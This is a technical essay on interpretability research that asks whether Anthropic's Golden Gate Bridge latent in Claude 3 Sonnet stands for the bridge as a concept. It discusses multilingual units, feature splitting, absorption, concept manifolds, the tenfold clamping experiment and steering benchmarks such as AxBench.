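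**A description without the name.** One could test the latent on "the suspension bridge that connects San Francisco with Marin County", which describes the Golden Gate Bridge, and on the same phrase ending in "Oakland", which describes the Bay Bridge. Only the ending differs, so any difference in activation must come from it. A latent for Marin County would also pass this test, so one would have to repeat it with other clues, such as the year of opening or the name of the chief engineer, Joseph Strauss. If the latent were active whenever the clues described the Golden Gate Bridge and inactive when they described the Bay Bridge, neither a name detector nor the blend could explain the result.

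The paper's text reports none of these four comparisons as a planned test. Its sample texts and pictures with high and low activations suggest that the latent distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge somewhat from other bridges. But these examples aren't matched pairs, and a blend would also respond more weakly to most other bridges.

The team did run planned comparisons on other latents. One latent, 1M/1013764, was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It was also active on the same misspelling in the programming languages C and Scheme, but not in an English request for directions, so it is not just a detector for that misspelling. It was active on other errors too, such as division by zero, so it is not just a detector for typing mistakes in code. Another latent, 1M/697189, responded to a function called "bar" when the function added two numbers but not when it multiplied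 them. Both comparisons keep a word fixed and change its context or meaning, whereas the bridge sentences change the words and keep the subject.

### Evidence from later models

In the announcement of the Sonnet results, Anthropic called its latents for cities, people and other entities "multimodal and multilingual". The paper itself claims this only for many latents and gives no overall figure. In March 2025, Anthropic published measurements of this kind for a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team took paragraphs on a range of topics, with French and Chinese translations by Claude, and recorded which learned units were active anywhere in each version. These units came from a network related to a sparse autoencoder. For two versions with sets of active units $A$ and $B$, the measure of overlap was

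$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of units active in both divided by the number active in at least one. Pairs of unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline.

Units in the middle of the model were more often shared between languages than those near the beginning and end, which were highly specific to one language. The proportion of shared units was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially notable between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script.

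The bridge latent comes from the middle of Sonnet, so these results make its response to six languages less surprising and less useful for choosing between the readings. If units in the middle layers are often multilingual, the invented blend would probably be multilingual too.

The Haiku work also included interventions, which the language check on the bridge latent lacks. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found groups of units for smallness and for oppositeness that were shared across the languages. When they replaced the units for "small" with units for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. They also replaced the units for opposites with units for synonyms, again from English, and the model gave a synonym in the right language. This second replacement worked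 only at about four times the natural strength, and the threshold was similar in all three languages.

These experiments show that later parts of a model can use the same units in several languages. A unit being active in several languages doesn't show that the model uses it in each. Of 27 units that the researchers assigned to the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. Templeton and colleagues don't report a comparable experiment on Sonnet, which would replace a latent for the Eiffel Tower with the bridge latent in a Chinese question about the tower's location and test whether the answer changed to the Chinese for "San Francisco".

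Other models show a similar division between layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained on text that was between 20% and 90% English. Its measure of how widely each unit is active across languages is highest in the middle layers. Prepositions and determiners, such as "the", are exceptions and remain largely specific to each language. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers could make a model answer in a different language from the prompt by changing a small set of units in its final layers. A model seems able to represent what a text is about largely separately from the language of its answer.

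*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes it less likely that such shared units are an effect of the dictionary methods. The study repeated the antonym experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary. It found neurons in the early and middle layers that tracked the meaning of the word regardless of language. Neurons for the language itself occurred throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers.

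Still, the bridge latent could have failed the language check, because Sonnet's dictionary could have contained one latent for English mentions of the bridge and another for Chinese ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found many latents specific to one language, mainly in the middle to late layers. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared translations of the same sentences into ten languages. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model mentioned earlier, it found latents far more closely tied to a single language than a randomly chosen latent was.

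Shared components can also carry different information in different languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how Gemma 2 2B processed prompts in several languages. The prompts used similar components, but the signals passing through those components still grouped by language. So a latent that is active on both the Greek and the English name may not carry everything Sonnet represents about either mention.

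Later evidence about pictures is more limited, because most research of this kind has concerned text. In notes from October 2025, Anthropic studied drawings made of text, including ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG, a code that describes shapes for a computer to draw. The blogger Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes the researchers' report that a unit active over the eyes of an ASCII face was also active for eyes in SVG code and in prose in various languages. They found similar units for mouths, ears, dogs and cats.

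These units' activity depended on the surrounding drawing. This is more informative than a response to a photograph of a famous bridge, because the same character or shape can be an eye in one drawing and something else in another. But Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's preliminary experiments, described at a lab meeting. The drawings also reach the model as text tokens, so they are weaker evidence about how Sonnet handles photographs, which it processes from pixels.

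## Neighbouring latents and the other latents active on the bridge's name

The dictionary that contains 34M/31164353 also has latents for San Francisco, for landmarks and for other bridges. If several latents together represent the Golden Gate Bridge, the others are probably among these. To find related latents, Templeton and colleagues searched for those with decoder directions similar to the bridge latent's and listed those most active on the bridge's name.

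### Which latents are nearby

The team measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

For $\mathbf{u}=(3,4)$ and $\mathbf{v}=(4,3)$, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, the similarity of two random directions typically differs from 0 by only about 0.01, so even a similarity of 0.2 means two latents have something in common.

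The closest neighbours include latents for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge. In its announcement, Anthropic also listed nearby latents for Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. Anthropic concluded that the model's organisation of concepts corresponds "at least somewhat" to human notions of similarity.

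Newsom and the Warriors have little in common with the bridge except their connection to the San Francisco area. Their latents are probably close to the bridge's because texts that mention one of them often mention the city too. Shared mentions can't fully explain why the latents for Skye and the Médoc are close, since those places seldom come up in texts about the bridge. But travel writers describe Skye, the Médoc and the bridge in similar ways, and a model can learn similar directions for things that occur in similar contexts, even if they never occur together. Either patterns of word use or a representation organised by meaning could therefore produce the whole order of neighbours.

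To tell whether latents are close because their subjects are alike or because they are associated, one would need cases where only one of these applies. The Brooklyn Bridge is also a bridge but is in another city, while Newsom is a politician connected to the same city as the Golden Gate Bridge. If likeness matters more, a latent for the Brooklyn Bridge should be closer to the Golden Gate Bridge latent than one for Newsom. Neither the paper's text nor the announcement names another bridge among the neighbours, but both give only selected examples, so this is weak evidence.

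Latents may also be neighbours because their concepts share vocabulary. Around a latent for immunology, Templeton and colleagues found clusters for diseases, vaccines and organs, and a separate cluster for immunity in legal and social contexts. Legal immunity has the same name as medical immunity but is related to it only by analogy.

The order of the neighbours doesn't favour any one of the three readings. Comparing two cases shows why. In the first, the bridge latent's direction is again the invented blend of San Francisco, sightseeing and suspension bridges, Alcatraz is the sum of San Francisco and sightseeing, and Skye is the sum of sightseeing and Scotland. In the second, each latent also has a component of length 3 that the others don't share.

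| Invented case | Similarity to Alcatraz | Similarity to Skye |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge direction is only a blend | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Each latent also has its own component | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Alcatraz is closer than Skye in both cases. The sizes of the similarities are more informative than their order, but the paper's text describes only the order. A better test would be to subtract the part of the bridge direction that can be built from the directions for San Francisco, sightseeing and suspension bridges. This would leave nothing in the first case and 75% of the squared length in the second, and researchers could then test whether Sonnet uses this remainder.

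### Five latents on one word

Templeton and colleagues also gave Sonnet the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and ranked latents by their activation on the last word.

| Rank | Latent | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages |
| 3 | 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" |
| 4 | 34M/21213725 | "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, in several languages, such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke" |
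| 5 | 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

This list is the best support so far for the shared reading. If someone ablated the bridge latent and left the other four active, the activation would still encode that the word is "bridge", that it belongs to a phrase with "Golden Gate", that it is part of a particular bridge's name and that the name refers to a landmark. Only one well-known structure fits all of this, so later layers could identify it from the combination. The bridge latent might therefore be one contributor among several, or even redundant.

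A defender of the concept reading can answer that the other four latents represent different things. Any mention of a bridge also has a spelling, a language and a place in a phrase, and Sonnet needs this information to continue the text. The latent for the word "bridge" is active on mentions of any bridge, so it doesn't represent this one in particular, just as a latent for surnames doesn't represent Kobe Bryant. Only the first latent on the list is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also the only one of the five among the top latents for the picture of the bridge, although that list has just four entries and Templeton and colleagues had filtered it. The other active latents seem to depend on whether Sonnet receives the name or a picture.

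The training loss gives the defender another argument. Suppose that the other latents leave part of the activation unexplained, and that this leftover extends a distance $a$ along the bridge latent's direction. If the bridge latent activates with strength $f$, the part of the loss that depends on it is

$$(a-f)^2 + 5f,$$

where 5 is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is smallest at $f = a - 2.5$, or at zero if $a$ is below 2.5. With an ideal encoder, the latent would therefore be active only when its direction supplied something substantial that the other four had not. Its strong activation on "Bridge" suggests that the other four do not account for everything in that direction.

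But the missing part need not be a dedicated representation of the bridge, because using one latent for a blend of topics can also lower the penalty. Suppose the activation contains the directions for San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing, each with strength 10 and at right angles to the others. Three separate latents would give a penalty of $5 \times 30 = 150$. One latent for the blend could reconstruct the same vector with a strength of $\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$, for a penalty of about 87. If the three topics occur together often enough, training can therefore favour the single latent, consistent with the association reading.

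The ranking may also leave out the co-active latents that most affect the model's output. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Templeton and colleagues ablated each active latent and measured how much this reduced Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, but the Lakers latent was the 70th most active across the prompt and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

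When the researchers instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. Sonnet evidently used different latents from the same cluster to answer different questions. Similarly, one latent might matter more for answering which city the bridge is in, and another for answering how it was built. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

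### One latent for San Francisco, then two, then eleven

Which other latents are active on the bridge's name also depends on the size of the dictionary. The 1M dictionary has one latent for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found that it is replaced by two narrower latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, which is called feature splitting. The new latents have directions close to the original's because they all still concern San Francisco.

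The loss explains why a larger dictionary does this. Suppose texts about visiting San Francisco produce the activation $(10, 3)$ and texts about its technology companies produce $(10, -3)$, where the first number is what they have in common. A dictionary can handle them in three ways. The totals below ignore shrinkage, the penalty's tendency to make activations too small.

| Latents available | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
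|---|---|---|---|
| One for San Francisco in general | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| One for San Francisco and one for each difference | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| One for visiting and one for technology | 0 | 52 | 52 |

The last option has the lowest loss, even after allowing for shrinkage. A small dictionary may have too few latents for it and use the first option instead. A larger one splits the topic into two latents whose directions have a similarity of about 0.83, because each contains a copy of the general San Francisco direction. The penalty thus favours narrow latents with overlapping content, even when a general direction and a separate difference would more naturally describe what the model represents.

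The 4M and 34M dictionaries contain a group of earthquake latents in this neighbourhood. The team found no counterpart for them in the 1M dictionary, so they seem to be new latents rather than the result of splitting.

### Whether the smaller dictionaries have a bridge latent

The text of the paper names no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the 1M or 4M dictionary. It mentions that 1M/887839, the landmarks latent in the smallest dictionary, responds to the bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. The texts that activate this latent most strongly mention the pyramids, the Alamo and the Louvre. The transit latent 1M/3 responds to bridges among other infrastructure. Together with the San Francisco latent, these two could describe the Golden Gate Bridge fairly well even if it has no latent of its own.

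Common concepts are more likely to have their own latents, so how often people mention the bridge gives some indication of whether to expect one for it. Templeton and colleagues established this pattern by testing 100 to 200 concepts from each category, such as cities or animals. For each concept, they ran a short prompt, took the five most active latents on its last token and asked Sonnet to explain what activated them. A human rater then judged whether an explanation was specific to the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, but "mid-20th century physicists" would not.

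"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. For all three dictionaries, the threshold was roughly one divided by the number of live latents.

| Dictionary | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 1M | One mention in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4M | One mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | One mention in 12 million tokens |

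By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly overlapped.

The rule is only a rough guide for the bridge, because the team chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and the paper doesn't give the frequency of "Golden Gate Bridge". But the 1M dictionary has latents for Kobe Bryant and the Lakers, and the 4M dictionary has latents for Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin. It would not be surprising if either dictionary also had a bridge latent, and the fact that the paper doesn't mention one isn't good evidence that there is none.

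If the 1M dictionary has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, comparing its reconstruction error on mentions of the bridge with the 34M dictionary's would be a useful test. All three dictionaries describe the same Sonnet activations, so the model's representation of the bridge can't depend on which one a researcher uses. If the 1M dictionary reconstructs the activations on those mentions well from general latents for landmarks, cities and bridges, the separate latent in the 34M dictionary would partly reflect that dictionary's size. If it reconstructs them badly, the general latents must be missing something particular to the bridge.

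We can't tell from the threshold whether a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training text or in the dictionary's matters more, because the two are similar. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reported training an autoencoder only on chess data and finding only latents about chess. So a concept that a model knows well can be missing from a dictionary just because the dictionary's training text didn't contain it.

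### Absorption

Splitting is more than a minor problem because a latent may not respond to everything its label covers. Chanin and colleagues tested this with words that begin with a given letter, where the right answer is clear. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But the latent was inactive on "short", although Gemma could spell that word.

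Another latent, for the word "short" in its various forms, was active instead and had absorbed the information that the word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues compared its direction with the direction of a simple classifier they had trained to recognise words starting with S. The similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the correct first letter. When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

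The researchers reproduced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, a small autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. When they changed the data so that one direction occurred only alongside a second, more common one, the latent for the common direction stopped activating whenever both were present. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released.

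The list for "Bridge" may show something similar. None of its top five latents is for San Francisco, although two of the four leading latents for the picture concern that city. Perhaps the bridge latent's direction already includes the direction for San Francisco, which would fit with its neighbours and make a separate San Francisco latent less necessary. The list does include latents for landmarks and for names of bridges, so the bridge latent's direction doesn't fully include theirs. But a San Francisco latent could be sixth, or Sonnet might represent the city less strongly at that word.

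One could test this the way Chanin and colleagues tested "short", by removing the San Francisco component from the bridge latent's direction before ablating it. If ablation then no longer affected Sonnet's answers about which city the bridge is in but still affected its answers about the bridge's design, the latent would carry at least two separable pieces of information.

### Whether latents are basic units

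Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary could give a unique and complete list of a model's basic concepts. They combined dictionaries of different sizes, which they call stitching, and concluded that dictionaries are incomplete. They also built what they call a meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. Latent directions in a large dictionary were often combinations of directions found in a smaller one.

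If someone applied this method to 34M/31164353, they might find that its direction is largely the sum of directions for San Francisco, landmarks and bridges. That would fit the association reading without refuting the concept reading. In the standard example from word vectors, the vector for "king" is roughly a sum of parts for royalty and maleness, and it still represents kings. A model can represent something as a sum of parts, provided that later layers respond to the combination differently from how they respond to its parts.

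Basic units should at least reappear when someone repeats the training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", which compared autoencoders with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the weights. Templeton and colleagues describe one dictionary of each size, so it is unknown whether a second 34M run would also produce a bridge latent with nearly the same direction. If it did not, it would be hard to maintain that this exact direction is how Sonnet represents the bridge. The association reading would still be possible even if the latent did reappear, because the loss could favour the same blend each time.

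The closest thing to such a check on Sonnet is a comparison of dictionaries of different sizes. Robert_AIZI took 22 safety-related latents that Templeton and colleagues had listed for the 1M dictionary, looked for related ones in their list for the 34M dictionary, and found counterparts for only 7. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing ones. That objection seems right, since a latent can be in the dictionary without being in the paper. The San Francisco latents have counterparts in all three dictionaries, which suggests that at least some topics reappear across dictionaries even when their boundaries change.

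### Curved representations

This instability may arise because some concepts don't correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the year. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation along the manifold, from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", changed the model's output smoothly.

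An autoencoder could represent a manifold with a small fixed group of latents whose directions together span it, just as two perpendicular directions are enough to locate any point on a flat circle. It could also tile the manifold, giving each latent its own stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance, and found a mixture of these two arrangements. The autoencoders used many more latents for each manifold than its dimension would require, and these latents overlapped. For years, some latents were active on every tenth year, according to the last digit, while others followed the decade.

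There are many ways to cut the same curve into stretches, so different random seeds could produce different latents that describe it equally well. Larger dictionaries might also cut a familiar curve into ever shorter stretches instead of learning rarer concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how autoencoders divide their latents between concepts as they grow, and finds that manifolds can affect this division differently in different regimes. If Sonnet represents places on something like a map, the eleven San Francisco latents could be tiles that cover one part of it.

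This work also raises doubts about using the neighbourhood map to find the bridge latent's partners. Bhalla and colleagues tested five ways of sorting nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, into the right groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed. Two latents that span the same manifold can be at right angles, and two that tile different parts of it can point in quite different directions. Conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, worked much better.

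The Ising model, a method from physics, assigns each pair of latents a coupling $J_{ij}$ after accounting for how often each latent is active and for the influence of the others. A positive coupling means that two latents tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one that they tend to exclude each other. Latents that span a manifold should have positive couplings, and those that tile separate parts of it should have negative ones.

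This method could show whether Sonnet's San Francisco latents tile a common structure and whether the bridge latent is part of it. If it is, the bridge latent should have negative couplings with its closest neighbours, such as the Alcatraz latent, since a word rarely refers to both landmarks. But negative couplings would not be enough to show a common structure, because latents for two unrelated landmarks would also rarely be active on the same word. One would also have to show, as Bhalla and colleagues did for days of the week, that moving the activation from one tile to the next changes Sonnet's output smoothly.

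It is unclear how much of this applies to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers chose concepts with continuous values, and there is no obvious series of intermediate cases between this bridge and Alcatraz. One direction may well be enough to represent a single landmark. The researchers also describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has established that real activations satisfy the mathematical definition.

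## Clamping the latent to ten times its maximum

To find out what the decoder direction of 34M/31164353 does, Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to ten times its highest recorded activation on the dictionary's training data. Sonnet then began to claim that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. How to interpret this result depends on exactly what the team changed inside the model.

### The procedure

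The team intervened at the middle layer, where the dictionary applies, and left Sonnet's weights alone. At each token, the steps are:

1. Run Sonnet up to the middle layer to get the activation $\mathbf{x}$.
2. Apply the autoencoder to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and subtract it from the activation to get the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Replace the bridge latent's natural activation $f$ with a chosen value $c$, keep all other latents as they are, and decode again.
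4. Add the error back and run the later layers on the result.

The team did this at every token position, so the change affects the question as well as each word of Sonnet's answer.

The four steps amount to something simpler. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length one. Step 3 changes a single term of the decoder's sum, from $f\mathbf{u}$ to $c\mathbf{u}$, so the new reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c-f)\mathbf{u}$. Adding the error back gives

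$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c-f)\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c-f)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The other latents and the error drop out of the result, so clamping the latent at its natural value would leave Sonnet unchanged. If the team had used the reconstruction without the error, every token would have lost up to 35% of the variance in its activation, and the team couldn't have distinguished the effect of clamping from the effect of that loss.

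Here is an example with invented numbers and only three dimensions. Anthropic has not published how many dimensions Sonnet has. In the example, the latent is inactive at this token, and its maximum activation is 8.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1, 5) |
| Reconstruction | (1.8, 1.4, 4.5) |
| Error | (0.2, −0.4, 0.5) |
| Decoder direction | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Clamped value | 10 × 8 = 80 |
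| New reconstruction | (49.8, 65.4, 4.5) |
| New activation, with the error | (50, 65, 5) |

The new activation is the old one plus 80 times the decoder direction, or (48, 64, 0). If the latent had already been active with strength 3, the procedure would have added 77 times the direction instead. As long as the natural activation stays within its usual range, clamping to ten times the maximum adds between nine and ten times the maximum. This is almost the same as adding one fixed vector at every token, so the encoder's output has little effect on the result.

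### "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

With the bridge latent clamped to ten times its maximum, Sonnet answered a chat-format question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Sonnet ordinarily describes itself as software. In another experiment, the unmodified model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. The paper gives only one example of the bridge answer and no figure for how often the model answered this way, although a public chatbot later let anyone try a clamped Sonnet.

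Templeton and colleagues named the latent by looking only at inputs that activate it. They then clamped it on a prompt where it was inactive, and the effect still matched the name. A similar experiment on the transit latent, 1M/3, made Sonnet mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The team considered such results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents.

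The argument does rule out the possibility that the name was an accident of the texts the team happened to inspect. If it had been, there would be no reason to expect the decoder direction to push Sonnet towards this bridge rather than any other subject. But training fits the decoder direction to whatever Sonnet's activations contain when the latent is active, which is mostly when a text concerns the bridge. Adding the direction on other texts makes Sonnet's activations resemble those. The same would happen with the invented blend, so the association reading predicts much the same result.

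The wording of the question may also explain why Sonnet claimed to be the bridge instead of just mentioning it. An answer to a question about physical form naturally starts with "I am" or "My form is" and then names a physical object. Clamping the latent pushes Sonnet strongly towards the bridge, which makes the bridge the most likely object to complete that sentence. This could happen without any change in Sonnet's representation of itself. Sonnet might name the bridge for the same reason if someone asked it to recommend a holiday destination.

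Another latent in the paper, 1M/80091, is more likely than the bridge latent to be involved in how Sonnet represents itself. It is active on a wide variety of chat prompts and seems to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. Clamping it to minus two times its maximum made Sonnet answer "Who are you?" with "I am a person who is here to help you." This latent is normally active when Sonnet answers questions, so the change is some evidence about the latent's normal role. The bridge latent, by contrast, was inactive on the prompt about physical form.

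Clamping a latent can show that Sonnet uses a representation, and isn't just being pushed towards a topic, if the effect requires more than words about the topic. Clamping the addition latent, 1M/697189, had such an effect. The team clamped it to five times its maximum and asked Sonnet for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. A push towards the topic of addition could produce the word "sum", but to answer 3, Sonnet had to add the two numbers in the prompt.

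In a comparable test for the bridge, a researcher could clamp the latent and ask Sonnet for a fact instead of a name, such as the year "it" opened, allowing only a one-word answer. The answer 1937 should become much more likely if later layers use the latent to retrieve stored facts about this bridge, but there is no reason to expect that if the latent only promotes words about the bridge. Without the one-word limit, Sonnet could write "Golden Gate Bridge" first and then retrieve the year from those words. A question about the city would be less useful because the blend already contains San Francisco.

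Clamping other directions equally strongly would also help. If the San Francisco latent led Sonnet to claim that it was the city, and the landmarks latent led to no particular claim, the bridge latent would at least contribute something its neighbours do not. The paper's text describes no such control for the question about physical form.

### Why ten times, and why not a hundred

Templeton and colleagues report that getting interesting results typically requires clamping a latent beyond its natural range, and that the strength needed varies from latent to latent. A latent for internal conflicts was effective at twice its maximum. The team used three times the maximum for code errors, five times for addition, ten times for scam emails and up to twenty times for a latent related to hatred and slurs.

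A calculation shows how the team's explanation, that related latents would normally be active too, might work. Suppose that on a normal mention of the bridge, the bridge latent has strength 8, and so do four related latents whose directions each have a similarity of 0.5 to the bridge direction. The total amount along the bridge direction is then

$$8 + 4 \times (0.5 \times 8) = 24.$$

Clamping only the bridge latent to 8 would supply a third of that. But reaching 80 with the help of related latents would take 18 of them instead of four. Co-activity may explain a factor of three more easily than a factor of ten.

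Part of the remainder may come from the team's goal. The latent reaches its natural strengths when a text mentions the bridge, and a mention doesn't make Sonnet claim to be the bridge. The added vector has to outweigh the rest of the activation, which still represents a conversation with an AI assistant.

Research on other models modestly supports the team's explanation. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with many latents at once. These methods score each latent by how much its activity differs between wanted and unwanted outputs, then combine the highest-scoring latents. Liu and colleagues suspected that splitting would lead such methods to miss useful latents, because a topic's fragments can have similar effects but very different scores. They therefore reserved some places for the nearest neighbours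 of high-scoring latents and weighted each neighbour by its similarity.

They tried this with four selection methods, two models and three tasks (changing sentiment, reducing toxic language and resolving conflicts between a prompt and what the model had learned). The success rate rose in all 24 combinations, but only three gains exceeded three percentage points. The largest was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for toxic language in Llama 2 7B. Neighbouring latents seem to contribute to the steering effect. But these were broad behaviours that involved a hundred or more latents, so we can infer little from the gains about a single landmark. In Sonnet, one could clamp the bridge latent together with the other latents active on the bridge's name, each at a natural value, and see whether a smaller multiple was enough.

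Clamping the latent to about a hundred times its maximum, positive or negative, typically makes Sonnet produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The team doesn't explain this, but the length of the added vector may be the reason. If Sonnet had 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation would have length 64 after the team's scaling. Transformers also commonly rescale an activation before each layer uses it, so the added vector's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the activation. The table again assumes that the maximum is 8 and that the added direction is at right angles to the original activation.

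| Clamped value | Length added | Share of squared length | Original activation left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum | 8 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 10 × maximum | 80 | 61% | 62% |
| 100 × maximum | 800 | 99.4% | 8% |

At a hundred times the maximum, the activations at all tokens become nearly identical, so later layers receive very little information about the question or the word Sonnet has just written. One would expect a model in that state to repeat a single token.

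With these numbers, even the tenfold clamp takes Sonnet far outside its normal range, and this affects more than the bridge direction. For example, if part of a later layer responds to San Francisco, and its direction has a similarity of only 0.2 to the bridge latent's, the clamp adds $0.2 \times 80 = 16$ along that direction. This is twice what a latent with a maximum of 8 would ever contribute there naturally. That part of the layer may then respond more strongly than it does to any real text about the city. The answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" could therefore depend on several neighbouring directions, even though the clamp changes only one latent.

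### Comparisons with other ways of steering

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with few-shot steering vectors, which can be made without a dictionary. To make one, they took one or two texts that involve a concept and similar texts that don't, and subtracted the average last-token activation of the second group from that of the first. They then added multiples of this vector to Sonnet's activations, adjusting the strength by hand until the output changed usefully or became incoherent.

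They did this for seven concepts. For gender bias and agreement, the few-shot vectors were about as effective as the latents. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the latents steered Sonnet usefully. A direction associated with a concept evidently doesn't always steer a model, which makes the successes with latents more impressive. But the team picked only concepts where a latent had already worked, so they could not have found one where only the few-shot vector worked.

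The Golden Gate Bridge was not among the seven, so it is unknown whether subtracting the activation for "the Brooklyn Bridge" from the one for "the Golden Gate Bridge" would have been enough to make Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. If it had been, the claim would be evidence that Sonnet has some direction for the bridge, but not that the direction is the one in the dictionary.

The team expected other methods to do as well or better when researchers have more than a few examples. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues tested this with AxBench, a benchmark for steering. It gives a model ordinary instructions while a steering method tries to introduce a concept into the answers. GPT-4o then awards 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency ($F$), following the instruction ($I$) and including the concept naturally ($C$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

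$$\frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignored the user's question would therefore score nothing. One that followed the instruction partly would score 1.5.

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attributed much of this gap to a poor choice of latents and repeated the test after filtering them. They used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, so layer 20 is at about the same relative depth as the layer Anthropic studied in Sonnet.

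| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues tested them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents in Arad and colleagues' test, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

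Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement. The filter raised the average score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered scores. The rest of the difference from the original AxBench figures must come from other changes in the test, such as how strongly they steered with each latent.

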